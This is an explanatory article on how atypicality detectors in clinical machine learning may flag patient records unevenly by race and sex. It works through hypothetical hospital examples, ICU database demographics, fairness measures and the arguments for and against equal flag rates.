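# Uneven flagging of atypical patient records by race and sex in clinical machine learning

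## What it means to flag a patient record as atypical

Clinical machine learning uses models trained on past patients to predict outcomes such as death, sepsis or a long hospital stay. Many of these systems include a detector, a program that compares each patient's record with the model's training data and flags records that look too different. Developers add detectors because models can fail badly on unfamiliar patients. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, note that a model's performance can drop drastically on hospital data only a couple of years away from its training data, possibly because of changes in demographics, treatment protocols and data collection. A detector that works well on average may still flag patients of one race or sex more often than others. Few studies count flags by group, so much of the evidence is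 indirect.

A hypothetical 52-year-old woman is in intensive care with sepsis. Her record lists a height of 155 cm and a weight of 138 kg. The hospital runs a model that estimates each patient's risk of death, and the detector flags her record, which means it marks the record as atypical. The flag's effect on her, or on anyone else, depends on how the hospital uses it.

Developers may use flags to clean training data, deleting a flagged patient's record before they build the next version of the model. This disadvantages later patients who resemble her, because the model has one fewer example to learn from. It doesn't affect the patient herself, whose treatment is over by then. If the detector flags a group too often, the model learns little about that group. Flagging the group too seldom leaves errors in its records, such as mistyped weights and impossible blood pressures, and the model learns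 from them.

In clinical use, flagging a woman's record as atypical can make the software withhold its prediction, which researchers call abstention. She then gets ordinary care without a risk score. If the model is accurate for women like her, she loses an early warning that other patients get, but if it is inaccurate for them, she is better off without the score. In the latter case, the concern is for patients whose atypical records the detector missed, because they still receive a confident score.

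The flag may also go to a person, such as a nurse who doubts the recorded weight and weighs the patient again. Review takes staff time and can delay a decision, so a group with many needless flags waits longer, and staff who see too many false alarms may stop reading them. But review also corrects mistakes, so a group that is rarely flagged gets fewer corrections. The same gap between two groups can therefore be a harm under one use of the flag and a mild benefit under another. The uses can also interact. If developers leave the records that got no prediction this year out of next year's training set, the next detector will rate similar patients as even more atypical.

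### How a detector makes a flag

A detector compares each new record with reference data, the records that define what counts as typical, usually the training set. It gives the record an atypicality score, which measures how much the record differs from the reference data, and flags the record if the score passes a threshold. Developers often set the threshold by choosing what share of the reference data to flag, though some systems use conformal prediction, a statistical method that ties the threshold to a chosen error rate. A threshold that flags 1% of all records may flag a larger or smaller share of the records from a particular group.

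One of the simplest scores is the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a record lies from the mean of the reference data, scaled by the covariance, which describes how widely each variable spreads and how the variables move together. In symbols, d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x is the record, μ the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. With two variables it reduces to

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

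where a and b are the record's distances from the two means, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the variables.

*The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), which describes a large American database of intensive care stays, reports a mean height of about 169 cm with a standard deviation of 14, and a mean weight of about 84 kg with a standard deviation of 27. Suppose the correlation between height and weight is 0.5, a figure chosen only for the example. The woman is one standard deviation below the mean in height and two above it in weight, so a = −1, b = 2 and d² = (1 + 2 + 4) / 0.75 = 9.33, which gives a distance of 3.06. A man of 183 cm who also weighs 138 kg is one standard deviation above the mean in height, so his d² is (1 − 2 + 4) / 0.75 = 4 and his distance is 2. If height and weight followed a two-variable normal distribution,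 1% of records would have a d² above 9.21. A threshold at that point flags her record but not his, although they weigh the same and their heights are equally far from the mean.

Her record is flagged because she is both short and heavy, whereas heavy people tend to be tall. At the mean height of 169 cm, her d² would have been 5.33 and her record would not have been flagged. But that mean pools men and women, and she falls below it partly because she is a woman.

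Other scores rest on different ideas of what makes a record strange:

- An isolation forest splits the data again and again, choosing a variable and a cut-off at random each time, until every record stands alone. Atypical records need few splits, so a short average path over many such trees means a high score.
- Local density methods look at a record's nearest neighbours. The best known, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the space is around a record with how crowded it is around those neighbours.
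- An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to do this well for common kinds of record, so a large reconstruction error suggests an uncommon one.
- Low classifier confidence needs no separate detector. If the prediction model puts a patient's risk of death near 50%, the system treats the case as unfamiliar.

Unlike the other measures, confidence reflects doubt about the prediction, not how unusual the record is. An ordinary patient can have an uncertain outlook. The opposite failure is more dangerous. Zadorozhny and colleagues point out that some classifiers are highly confident in regions where they had no training data, so they recommend models that learn the distribution of the data itself. Those models also differ considerably from one another. Using records from the intensive care unit of Amsterdam University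 Medical Centers, they tested whether detectors would rank COVID-19 patients as more atypical than the ordinary patients in the reference data. A normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates how probable each record is, scored over 90% on a scale where 50% is guessing, while an autoencoder scored above 70%. Detectors that disagree this much about which patients are unusual can also disagree about which racial group is unusual.

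### What a flag may catch

The woman's score is 3.06 whatever the explanation for her weight, and there are several possible ones.

Perhaps someone entered her weight in pounds as kilograms. Her true weight would then be 63 kg, her d² would fall to about 1.1, and the flag would have caught an erroneous record. Hospital data contain many such errors. Pollard and colleagues explain that eICU's bedside monitor readings were archived without a human check. People who prepare data for research also introduce some errors. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) report in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* that they shifted the birth dates of patients over 89 to protect their privacy, so these patients appear to be more than 300 years old. Any detector that uses age will flag them. Women outnumber men among the very old in the general population, so such an artefact could produce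 more flags for women even if staff recorded their data as carefully as men's.

The weight may be correct. A body mass index of 57 is rare but real, and a model could learn something from a correct record of one. Salih (2024), in *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine*, argues that developers should never remove outliers (records far from most others in the dataset) from medical data, because each is a patient and some may be cases that nobody has studied. He suggests grouping the extreme records and modelling them separately. He gives no data to support this argument, and it goes too far if the weight was mistyped, because keeping the error helps nobody. The argument is much stronger for values that someone has checked.

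Or she may have severe burns, with litres of resuscitation fluid adding to her weight. APACHE IV, a standard score for predicting death in intensive care, makes no prediction for burns patients. If the hospital's model has the same limit, she is outside the population its developers intended it for, and the accuracy of her record does not justify giving her a prediction. Researchers call a record out-of-distribution when it comes from a different population or process than the reference data.

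The intended population is easy to confuse with the reference data, and the difference is important for race. Zadorozhny and colleagues suggest testing detectors on patients who fall outside a study's inclusion criteria, giving age and race as examples. If a detector built on data without Asian patients flagged an Asian patient, it would be technically correct. But a hospital that treats Asian patients intends the model for them too, so the flag is a sign that the reference data are too narrow, not that the patient is unsuitable.

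Groups may also differ in how many flags they should get. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) lists poorer data quality as a source of bias separate from under-representation, since some groups' records may be less complete or less accurate. A detector should find more errors in groups whose records contain more of them, so a fairness measure that only compares how often each group gets flagged can mislead.

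### Why accurate records from a small group can look atypical

Suppose the reference data hold two groups, and the smaller group, with 5% of the records, averages 1.5 standard deviations higher on some blood test. Both groups have the same spread, and every value is correct. The overall mean is then close to the majority's mean, and a detector that flags anything more than two overall standard deviations from it will flag about 3.6% of the majority and 25% of the minority. If the groups were equal in size and nothing else changed, the detector would flag about 4% of each. The minority's higher flag rate therefore comes from its small share of the data combined with its different average, and neither would be enough alone.

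Zadorozhny and colleagues warn of the same effect for outcomes. If few patients in the training data died, for example, a detector may wrongly flag similar new patients as atypical, even though they are an essential part of the data. They do not extend the warning to racial groups, but patients from a group with few records in the training data could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

Even a small group will get fewer flags than the majority if its values cluster tightly around the overall mean. Flagging also depends on the kind of score. The local outlier factor compares a record with its neighbours, so a small but compact group can avoid being flagged if it has enough members to be one another's neighbours. If it has only a handful, their neighbours come from the majority and the records look isolated again.

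Leaving race and sex out of the detector's inputs removes little, because the other variables carry much of the same information, as height did for the invented patient. Zadorozhny and colleagues demonstrated this with a medical state rather than a demographic group. None of their variables directly recorded whether a patient was on a ventilator, yet most of their detectors gave ventilated patients higher scores, having picked up the difference from the other variables. Ventilation probably leaves a stronger trace in a record than race does, so the result shows that detectors can respond to an attribute missing from their inputs, but not how strongly they respond to race.

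A patient's record also reflects the care they received. *Evaluating the Fairness of the MIMIC-IV Dataset and a Baseline Algorithm* (Kakadiaris, 2024) built a model of length of stay without using race, sex or insurance, then compared the underlying records across groups. Black patients appeared to have had fewer laboratory tests and fewer drugs in their first 24 hours of intensive care than other patients. Women had more tests than men but fewer drugs. These averages are not adjusted for how ill the patients were, so they provide little evidence of why care differed. Whatever the reason, the differences are present in the records a detector evaluates.

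The difference could push the score in either direction. A sparse record may look atypical if the detector uses missing tests as information. But developers often fill in missing values. Meng and colleagues replaced any variable that a patient lacked entirely with its average in the training data, and a record full of averages looks more typical than it should. Patients with fewer tests could then be flagged too rarely.

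### The MIMIC and eICU databases

Much research on intensive care models relies on a few public databases. MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, comes from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adults from 2001 to 2012, along with several thousand newborns. MIMIC-IV covers adults from 2008 on. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) report in *MIMIC-IV* that version 3.1 includes 364,627 people, many of whom only visited the emergency department. They did not clean the data, so that it would reflect real practice, and they warn of implausible values. eICU contains 200,859 stays from 2014 and 2015 at 208 hospitals across the United States that used a remote monitoring service run by Philips.

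The paper that introduced MIMIC-III gives no racial breakdown. *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022) gives one for a widely used subset, adults who stayed in intensive care for more than 48 hours. For MIMIC-IV, *Dataset Demographics*, a page from BCBI, an informatics centre at Brown University, counts patients with at least one hospital admission.

| | MIMIC-III subset | MIMIC-IV, version 3.1 | eICU |
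|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | 21,139 intensive care stays | 223,452 hospital patients | 200,859 unit stays |
| White | 71.2% | 65.8% | 77.3% |
| Black | 9.5% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 3.2% | 5.9% (with Portuguese) | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.3% | 4.7% (with Pacific Islander) | 1.6% |
| Other, multiple or unknown | 13.8% | 10.6% | 6.7% (with Native American) |
| Female | 45.0% | 52.7% | 46.0% |
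| Source | Röösli and colleagues | Brown BCBI | Pollard and colleagues |

Women make up nearly half or more of the patients in each database, while every racial minority is a small group. Group size is therefore a bigger problem for racial minorities than for women, at least in models that cover a whole database. Specialised units are less balanced by sex. In MIMIC-III's cardiac surgery unit, for example, almost two thirds of the patients were men.

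Some groups are too small for a reliable count of flags. MIMIC-IV labels 481 hospital patients as American Indian or Alaska Native. At a threshold that flags 1% of records, about five of them would get a flag, and two more or two fewer would change the rate by 40%.

Race labels need care. In both editions of MIMIC, race comes from the hospital's administrative record of each admission. According to MIT's guide to MIMIC-III, a patient's recorded ethnicity occasionally changes between admissions, so anyone counting flags per patient has to decide which entry to use. MIMIC-IV has 33 labels, including "unable to obtain" and "patient declined to answer", and researchers merge them in different ways. In eICU, staff chose from a list of six options, published by MIT, which treats Hispanic as an alternative to Caucasian or African American, so a patient who is both Black and Hispanic has to be recorded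 as one or the other.

A high number of flags among patients whose race is recorded as "other" may reflect severe illness and have little to do with ethnicity. In the MIMIC-III subset, 18.7% of stays in this category ended in death, compared with 12.9% for White patients. One likely reason is that staff cannot ask unconscious patients about their race, so the sickest patients are more likely to be recorded as "other".

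Sex data are only somewhat simpler than race data. MIMIC records each patient's sex as a single letter. MIT's guide to MIMIC-IV defines this field as "genotypical sex", while Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, call it "administrative gender". The second term fits better because hospital clerks normally fill in the field. eICU also allows "other" and "unknown", but only 177 stays have either value.

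MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap from 2008 to 2012, and a patient who appears in both has a different ID number in each. A pattern found in all of MIMIC-III and again in MIMIC-IV may therefore partly reflect the same Boston patients being counted twice. To avoid this, researchers can use the CareVue subset of MIMIC-III, which Johnson and colleagues published and which includes only patients who are not in MIMIC-IV. eICU is a better check because it contains no data from the Boston hospital, but its hospitals differ in what they record. Only 152 of the 208 have any data on drug infusions. If the other 56 serve a different racial mix of patients, a missing infusion record also carries information about race.

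## Measures of uneven flagging

At a hypothetical hospital, a detector scores the records of 8,000 White and 2,000 Black patients and flags the 500 most atypical (5%). Clinicians then read all 10,000 records without knowing which were flagged. They mark a record as truly atypical if it contains a serious error or belongs to a patient outside the model's intended population, and mark every other record as sound. No real hospital would pay clinicians to read every record, but complete counts allow a comparison of the measures on the same patients.

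| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Truly atypical records | 240 | 100 |
| Truly atypical records with a flag | 180 | 75 |
| Sound records with a flag | 180 | 65 |
| All flags | 360 | 140 |

### Flag rates

A group's flag rate is its number of flags divided by its number of patients. The rate is 4.5% for White patients and 7% for Black patients. The flag-rate difference is therefore 2.5 percentage points, which means 1,000 Black patients receive 25 more flags than 1,000 White patients. This measure is useful for working out how many people a gap affects. The flag-rate ratio is 7 divided by 4.5, or 1.56, so a Black patient is 56% more likely to get a flag. When flags are rare, the difference can look negligible while the ratio is large. If the rates were 0.45% and 0.7%, the difference would be 0.25 percentage points and the ratio would still be 1.56.

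Papers differ in which group's flag rate they use as the numerator. *FAIROD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021), which presents an outlier detector designed to flag groups equally, divides the majority's flag rate by the minority's. This hospital's ratio would then be 0.64.

A common rule of thumb for such ratios comes from American employment law. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, trace it to federal guidelines of 1978, under which an employer may be liable if one group's hiring rate is less than four fifths of another's. This four-fifths rule is a poor guide when flags are rare, because the same 500 flags pass or fail depending on which outcome the auditor counts. The ratio of 0.64 seems to fail, but it compares rates of being flagged, which usually isn't a benefit as being hired is. If the software withholds its prediction for flagged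 patients, the benefit is getting a prediction. Since 93% of Black patients and 95.5% of White patients get one, the ratio is 0.97, which easily passes.

An advantage of comparing flag rates between groups is that it doesn't require knowing which flags were right. Researchers call equal rates statistical parity. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) explain that many legal and professional frameworks rely on it because reliable labels are scarce. For example, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires this kind of comparison when an organisation uses profiling to select people for closer investigation. A flag that sends a record to a nurse is a similar kind of selection, though it is meant to help the patient.

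### Correct and mistaken flags

With the clinicians' labels, it is possible to separate the flags that were right from those that were wrong.

| Measure | Formula | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | truly atypical ÷ all patients | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Flag rate | flags ÷ all patients | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| True-flag rate | truly atypical with a flag ÷ truly atypical | 75% | 75% |
| False-flag rate | sound with a flag ÷ sound | 2.3% | 3.4% |
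| Precision | truly atypical with a flag ÷ flags | 50% | 54% |

The true-flag rate is the share of records needing a flag that the detector finds, and here it is the same for both groups. The false-flag rate is the risk that a patient with a sound record gets a flag, and it is about one and a half times as high for Black patients as for White patients. A reviewer notices precision, the share of flags that are justified. A nurse who works through the flags will find that half of those on White patients and slightly more than half of those on Black patients were justified, and she may conclude that the detector works a little better for Black patients. She would be right about the flags on her list, but she never sees the thousands of sound records without a flag, so she cannot notice that Black patients run a higher risk of a false flag.

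The measure that matters most depends on how the flag is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and false positives for a decision to detain someone. Clinical flags can resemble either case. When flagged records go to review, the true-flag rate matters more, because missed errors stay in the records. When flags lead to deletion or abstention, the false-flag rate matters more, because the mistakes affect usable records. Precision matters most to the staff who read the flags.

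The flag rate combines several of these quantities. Writing f for the flag rate, p for the base rate, t for the true-flag rate and e for the false-flag rate, Bargh and colleagues use the identity

f = p·t + (1 − p)·e

The product p·t is the share of patients with a correct flag, and (1 − p)·e is the share with a mistaken one. Both shares are 2.25% for White patients, while for Black patients they are 3.75% and 3.25%. Correct flags therefore account for 1.5 points of the 2.5-point gap in flag rates, and mistaken flags for 1 point. An auditor who saw only the flag rates could not tell this hospital from one where mistaken flags caused the whole gap.

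### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Suppose the developers improve the detector until its true-flag and false-flag rates are the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's identity from the other's gives

difference in flag rates = (difference in base rates) × (t − e)

Bargh and colleagues prove from this that the flag rates can also be equal only if the base rates are equal or t equals e. If t equals e, the detector flags sound records as often as atypical ones, so it is no better than chance. At the invented hospital, the base rates differ by 2 points and t − e is about 73% for White patients. If the detector treated Black patients' records with the same accuracy, their flag rate would be about 1.5 points higher than the White rate.

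Precision conflicts with the error rates for a similar reason. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings are two sides of the same fact. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, and the quantities obey the equation

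e = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

where v is precision. If v and t are equal in both groups but p is not, e has to differ.

Each row of the table below gives the figures for the hospital's Black patients that would follow if the detector performed equally for Black and White patients on two of the measures. The figures for White patients are the same in every row.

| Equal to the White rates | Flag rate | True-flag rate | False-flag rate | Precision |
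|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-flag and false-flag rates | 6.0% | 75% | 2.3% | 63% |
| True-flag rate and precision | 7.5% | 75% | 3.9% | 50% |
| Flag rate and true-flag rate | 4.5% | 75% | 0.8% | 83% |

The current detector is closest to the middle row. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describes the general pattern, in which groups with different base rates can have equal true-positive rates and equal precision only if their false-positive rates differ.

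The bottom row is the hardest to achieve because it requires a detector that makes only 15 mistakes among 1,900 sound records of Black patients, compared with 65 now. The hospital could instead raise the threshold for Black patients until only 90 of them were flagged, but that would also remove correct flags. If it removed the same share of correct and mistaken flags, the detector would find 48 of the 100 truly atypical records instead of 75. A good detector would probably still lose some correct flags, but fewer than that, because its mistaken flags would tend to have lower scores.

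Setting a separate threshold for each group can make their error rates nearly equal. In a numerical example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a common threshold produces a false-positive rate of 26.7% in one group and misses 28.2% of its positive cases. In the second group, the figures are 9.3% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold changes them to 26.9% and 26.6%, almost the same as the first group's. Because the groups' base rates still differ, their precision must then differ too, by Chouldechova's equation.

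How much this matters in practice is less clear. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the proofs concern exact equality, which few practitioners demand. They write that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 points in false-positive rates may be acceptable, depending on the use. They find that if small differences are allowed, many possible models come close to equality on false positives, false negatives and precision together, even when base rates differ moderately. In the invented hospital, for example, the groups have the same true-flag rate and differ by about 1 point on the false-flag rate and by less than 4 points on precision.

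But a tolerance in percentage points is too generous for rare flags. A difference of 1 point raises a Black patient's risk of a false flag by almost half. For a detector that flags 1% of records, a tolerance of 2 points would allow nearly any gap. A tolerance for flagging is more informative as a ratio, reported with the number of patients it affects. Bell and colleagues also leave flag rates out of their three measures, so their result is less reassuring for someone who wants flag rates to be equal as well.

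### From average scores to flags

All the measures so far depend on where the hospital sets its threshold. Researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare groups without choosing a threshold. AUROC normally measures a classifier's performance, and *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) defines it as the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. The Amsterdam detectors' results for COVID-19 patients were AUROCs.

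The between-group AUROC replaces positive and negative cases with two groups of patients:

AUROC = P(S_B > S_W) + ½·P(S_B = S_W)

Here S_B is the atypicality score of a random Black patient and S_W that of a random White patient. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tends to score higher. The calculation needs no labels, so a high value does not show whether one group's records contain more errors or the detector gives high scores to sound records from that group.

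Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, propose a version that uses labels. Applied to flags, it would compare how often a truly atypical record from a Black patient scores higher than a sound one from a White patient with how often a truly atypical record from a White patient scores higher than a sound one from a Black patient. When they applied it to existing risk scores, including one for cardiac arrest, it revealed disparities that measuring performance within each group did not show. It is a better measure where labels exist, but most detectors have no labels available.

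An AUROC of 0.55 means that in about 55 of 100 random pairs of one Black and one White patient, the Black patient has the higher score. This small shift in scores can have a large effect on flag rates because only the records with the highest scores are flagged.

To see how large, suppose White patients' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Black patients' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by d. The difference between a random Black score and a random White score is then also normal, with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The chance that this difference is above zero is

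AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to d/√2 = 0.126, so d = 0.178, less than a fifth of a standard deviation. A threshold that flags 5% of White patients is at 1.645. For Black patients, that is only 1.645 − 0.178 = 1.467 standard deviations above their own mean, and 7.1% of them score higher. More generally, a threshold at c flags a share 1 − Φ(c − d) of the shifted group.

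| Between-group AUROC | Black flag rate if White rate is 5% | If White rate is 1% | If White rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.55 | 7.1% | 1.6% | 0.18% |
| 0.60 | 9.9% | 2.5% | 0.31% |
| 0.70 | 18.3% | 5.7% | 0.94% |

The ratio of flag rates grows as flags become rarer. At an AUROC of 0.60, Black patients are flagged about twice as often as White patients when the White rate is 5% and about three times as often when it is 0.1%. A ratio measured at one threshold therefore cannot be used as the ratio at another. Under the same assumptions, one can also calculate the shift and AUROC from the flag rates. Rates of 4.5% and 7% imply a shift of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.56, which a researcher might easily report as "close to chance".

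Real atypicality scores are rarely normal. Reconstruction errors, for instance, often have a long upper tail. But the AUROC and the flag rates depend only on the order of the scores, so the formula still holds if an order-preserving transformation, such as taking logarithms, makes both groups' scores normal with the same spread.

Unequal spread is a serious problem. With standard deviations σ_W and σ_B and means μ_W and μ_B, the formula becomes

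AUROC = Φ((μ_B − μ_W) / √(σ_W² + σ_B²))

If the two groups' mean scores are equal, the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the spreads are. But if Black patients' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and White patients' scores 1, a threshold that flags 5% of White patients will flag 8.5% of Black patients. A group can even have higher scores on average, and so an AUROC above 0.5, yet be flagged less often. If Black patients' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a mean high enough for an AUROC of 0.55, the same threshold flags only 3.2% of them.

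*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) notes that the AUROC can measure how similar two distributions are. It is a weak measure for flagging because it gives the middle of the scores as much weight as the extremes. If a study reports only a between-group AUROC, it gives evidence of whether one group tends to score higher, but readers can infer flag rates from it only by assuming that both groups' scores are equally spread. Flag rates at the actual threshold are much better evidence.

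### What a fair detector should do

Shekhar and colleagues list five properties that an outlier detector should ideally have. The invented detector has some of them.

- Detection effectiveness means that precision is higher than the overall base rate, so that reviewing flags finds more problems than reviewing random records. At the hospital, 51% of all flags are correct and 3.4% of all records are truly atypical.
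- Treatment parity means that the detector would make the same decision about a record whether or not it knew the patient's group. Counts cannot show this. It depends on the detector's inputs.
- Statistical parity means equal flag rates. The detector lacks this property, with rates of 4.5% and 7%.
- Group fidelity means equal true-flag rates, and the detector has it, with 75% for both groups.
- Base rate preservation means that precision in each group equals the group's base rate. The detector is far from this, with precision of 50% and 54% against base rates of 3% and 5%.

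Group fidelity is included because statistical parity alone permits "laziness". A program that flagged a random 5% of each group would have perfect parity and be useless. A worse program could select White patients carefully and Black patients at random, while still flagging both groups at equal rates. It would flag 100 Black patients, of whom only about five would have truly atypical records.

Treatment parity is questionable in medicine because ignoring race or sex can make a detector less fair if the same value means different things in different groups. A detector given the sex of the 155 cm woman could compare her height with other women's instead of a pooled mean, and might make fewer mistakes. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024), a review of fairness in health models, gives a related example. Family history predicts cancer less reliably for Black patients because it is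 less well recorded for them, and one group of researchers found that adding race to a colorectal cancer model improved its performance.

Base rate preservation is also odd because random picking within a group would achieve precision equal to the base rate. Shekhar and colleagues want it because organisations may later use reviewed flags as training data. Their concern is reasonable, since a model trained only on the hospital's 500 reviewed flags would learn that atypical records are almost equally common in both groups, 50% and 54%, although they are two thirds more common among Black patients. But Shekhar and colleagues prove that no detector can combine equal flag rates and detection effectiveness with precision equal to the base rate in every group. They also consider a milder version, which preserves only the ratio of the base rates, but drop the property because checking it requires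 labels.

Group fidelity also requires labels. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) explains that developers cannot optimise a detector for any measure based on true labels if they have no labels during training. As a substitute, FairOD tries to keep the order in which an ordinary detector ranked the records within each group. This works only if the ordinary detector ranks each group's records well. For example, if it ranks Black patients' records badly because they contain fewer tests, FairOD will tend to keep the bad ranking while making the flag rates equal.

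Davidson and Ravi (2020), in *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection*, test the output of any existing detector rather than build a new one. Their method searches for a description, made only of protected attributes such as sex and race, that fits the flagged people much better than the rest. If it finds one, they consider the output unfair, and the description shows who is affected. Otherwise, they consider the output fair at the chosen settings.

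An example with eight people shows why attributes need to be tested together. A detector flags two married men and two unmarried women, but not two unmarried men and two married women. It flags half of each sex and half of each marital status, so it looks fair when either attribute is tested alone. But it flags every married man and no married women. The description "male or unmarried" fits all four flagged people and only two of the other four, so a search over combinations of attributes can detect the pattern. The same could happen with race and sex if a detector flagged Black women and White men most often.

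An expert chooses two tolerances: α, the number of unflagged people the description may fit, and β, the number of flagged people it may miss. These choices largely decide the result. At one setting that Davidson and Ravi suggest, the output counts as unfair only if at least half of the people who fit the description have a flag. The invented hospital passes because only 7% of its Black patients have one, but a group with a flag rate of 45% would also pass. To detect the hospital's gap using the description "Black", the expert would have to set α to at least 1,860, the number of unflagged Black patients, and β to at least 360, the number of flagged White patients.

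A related weakness of their version of the four-fifths rule is that it compares numbers of flagged people instead of rates. It allows five flagged women for every four flagged men, which is suitable only when the groups are the same size. The hospital flags 360 White and 140 Black patients, so by numbers alone, White patients would seem to have too many flags.

Davidson and Ravi also prove that the search is computationally hard in general, and argue that developers therefore cannot easily design a detector to evade it. They acknowledge that this protection is weak when there are few attributes. For race and sex alone, an auditor can list every combination and compare the flag rates.

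### Who decides the base rate

Every measure except flag rates and the between-group AUROC depends on the clinicians' decision about which records are truly atypical. The decision is easy for some records, such as one with a mistyped weight, but others require judgement. An accurate record of a very unusual patient could count as atypical, because the training data include few patients like her, or as sound, because nothing is wrong with it and the hospital wants the model to serve her.

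That judgement can change the result. Suppose 40 of the 100 atypical records from Black patients are accurate and unusual only because the reference data contain few similar patients. The detector flagged 30 of these 40, and a second team of clinicians judges all 40 to be sound. The base rate for Black patients then falls from 5% to 3%, the same as for White patients. The true-flag rate is still 75%, since the detector flagged 45 of the remaining 60. But the false-flag rate rises from 3.4% to 4.9%, more than twice the White rate, and precision falls from 54% to 32%. From the same flags, the first team would report that Black patients' records have more problems, and the second that the detector makes more mistakes about Black patients.

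The second team's definition is better for a hospital that intends to treat everyone. If unfamiliarity to the model counts as a valid reason for a flag, flags on a group with few records will count as correct just because the reference data contains few records like them. A base rate needs a standard that does not depend on the reference data, such as whether a value is accurate or whether the patient meets the model's written criteria.

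Labels from ordinary hospital data have their own biases. Gao and colleagues describe a commercial program that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need when selecting patients for extra care. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally healthy White patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. A detector's labels could be biased in the same way. If staff correct errors more often in the records of patients they see more, a count of past corrections would give those patients a higher base rate, even if errors were equally common in all groups.

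### Are unequal flag rates unfair in themselves?

Without a trustworthy base rate, one option is to demand equal flag rates and leave the reasons aside. Deepak P and Abraham (2020), in *Fair Outlier Detection*, defend this position. They argue that groups should share the inconvenience of being classed as outliers in proportion to their size, whatever anyone believes about how common problems are in each group. Their argument has roughly these steps:

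1. A flag is a burden on the person who gets it.
2. People do not choose their race or sex.
3. Burdens should not depend on things that people did not choose.
4. If flag rates differ by race or sex, the burden of flags depends on race or sex.
5. Unequal flag rates are therefore unfair.

The claim that burdens should not depend on things people do not choose comes from luck egalitarianism, a family of theories that regard inequalities due to bad luck as unjust. Deepak P and Abraham also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, whose work supports the claim less strongly. As Hertweck and colleagues explain, Rawls accepted inequalities that arise from people's different natural abilities, provided that social class does not influence those inequalities and the worst-off benefit most.

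Treating a flag as a burden makes sense in policing and fraud detection, the applications that motivate many papers on fair outlier detection. In a hospital, it makes sense only for some uses. A flag that leads to a corrected record helps the patient, so equal flag rates would distribute that help without regard to need.

The argument from luck also applies to severe burns and rare diseases, which patients do not choose either. If every unchosen burden were unfair, the detector would be unfair to nearly everyone it flags, and comparing races would be irrelevant. Singling out race and sex requires a further reason, such as a history of discrimination or the danger of reinforcing stereotypes. Deepak P and Abraham mention stereotypes, and this may be the stronger part of their case.

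The main objection to statistical parity is that base rates may differ between groups. Gao and colleagues report that, for this reason, health researchers seldom use it. Multiple sclerosis is more common in women than in men, so a model that predicted it equally often for both would get the rate wrong for at least one sex. Likewise, if 5% of Black patients' records and 3% of White patients' records contain serious errors, a detector with equal flag rates must either miss more of the errors in Black patients' records or raise more false alarms about White patients' records. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) makes the more general objection that enforcing parity can lead a classifier to give people results they do not deserve in order to make the rates match.

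The same paper counters that base rates may not be the best guide to a fair decision if past mistreatment explains the difference between them. This also applies to hospital records, and the apparent shortfall in laboratory tests for Black patients in Boston may be an example. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that low-income patients have more missing measurements, partly because of unequal access to care. If records are incomplete because patients received less care, withholding a prediction from those patients disadvantages them a second time.

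Hertweck and colleagues sort such cases by whether groups differ only in the data, because someone measured them differently, or in reality. A real difference may or may not come from unjust circumstances. One of their examples is a genetic disease that is more common in a population because its members descend from a small number of founders. Spending more on tests for that population treats groups unequally, but it is plausibly just, because it reduces a disadvantage that nobody chose. A detector that flagged more of these patients for a specialist's attention could be fair for the same reason.

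They then test the rule that seems to follow, that rates should be equal whenever groups start out with equal potential and injustice has made them differ. They conclude that the rule does not always hold, and that knowing a difference is unjust is not enough to decide whether decisions should be equal. In flagging, for example, suppose overworked staff at an underfunded clinic mistype patients' weights more often, and most of the clinic's patients are Black. The higher error rate is unjust, but the errors are real, and flagging fewer records would leave more of them uncorrected.

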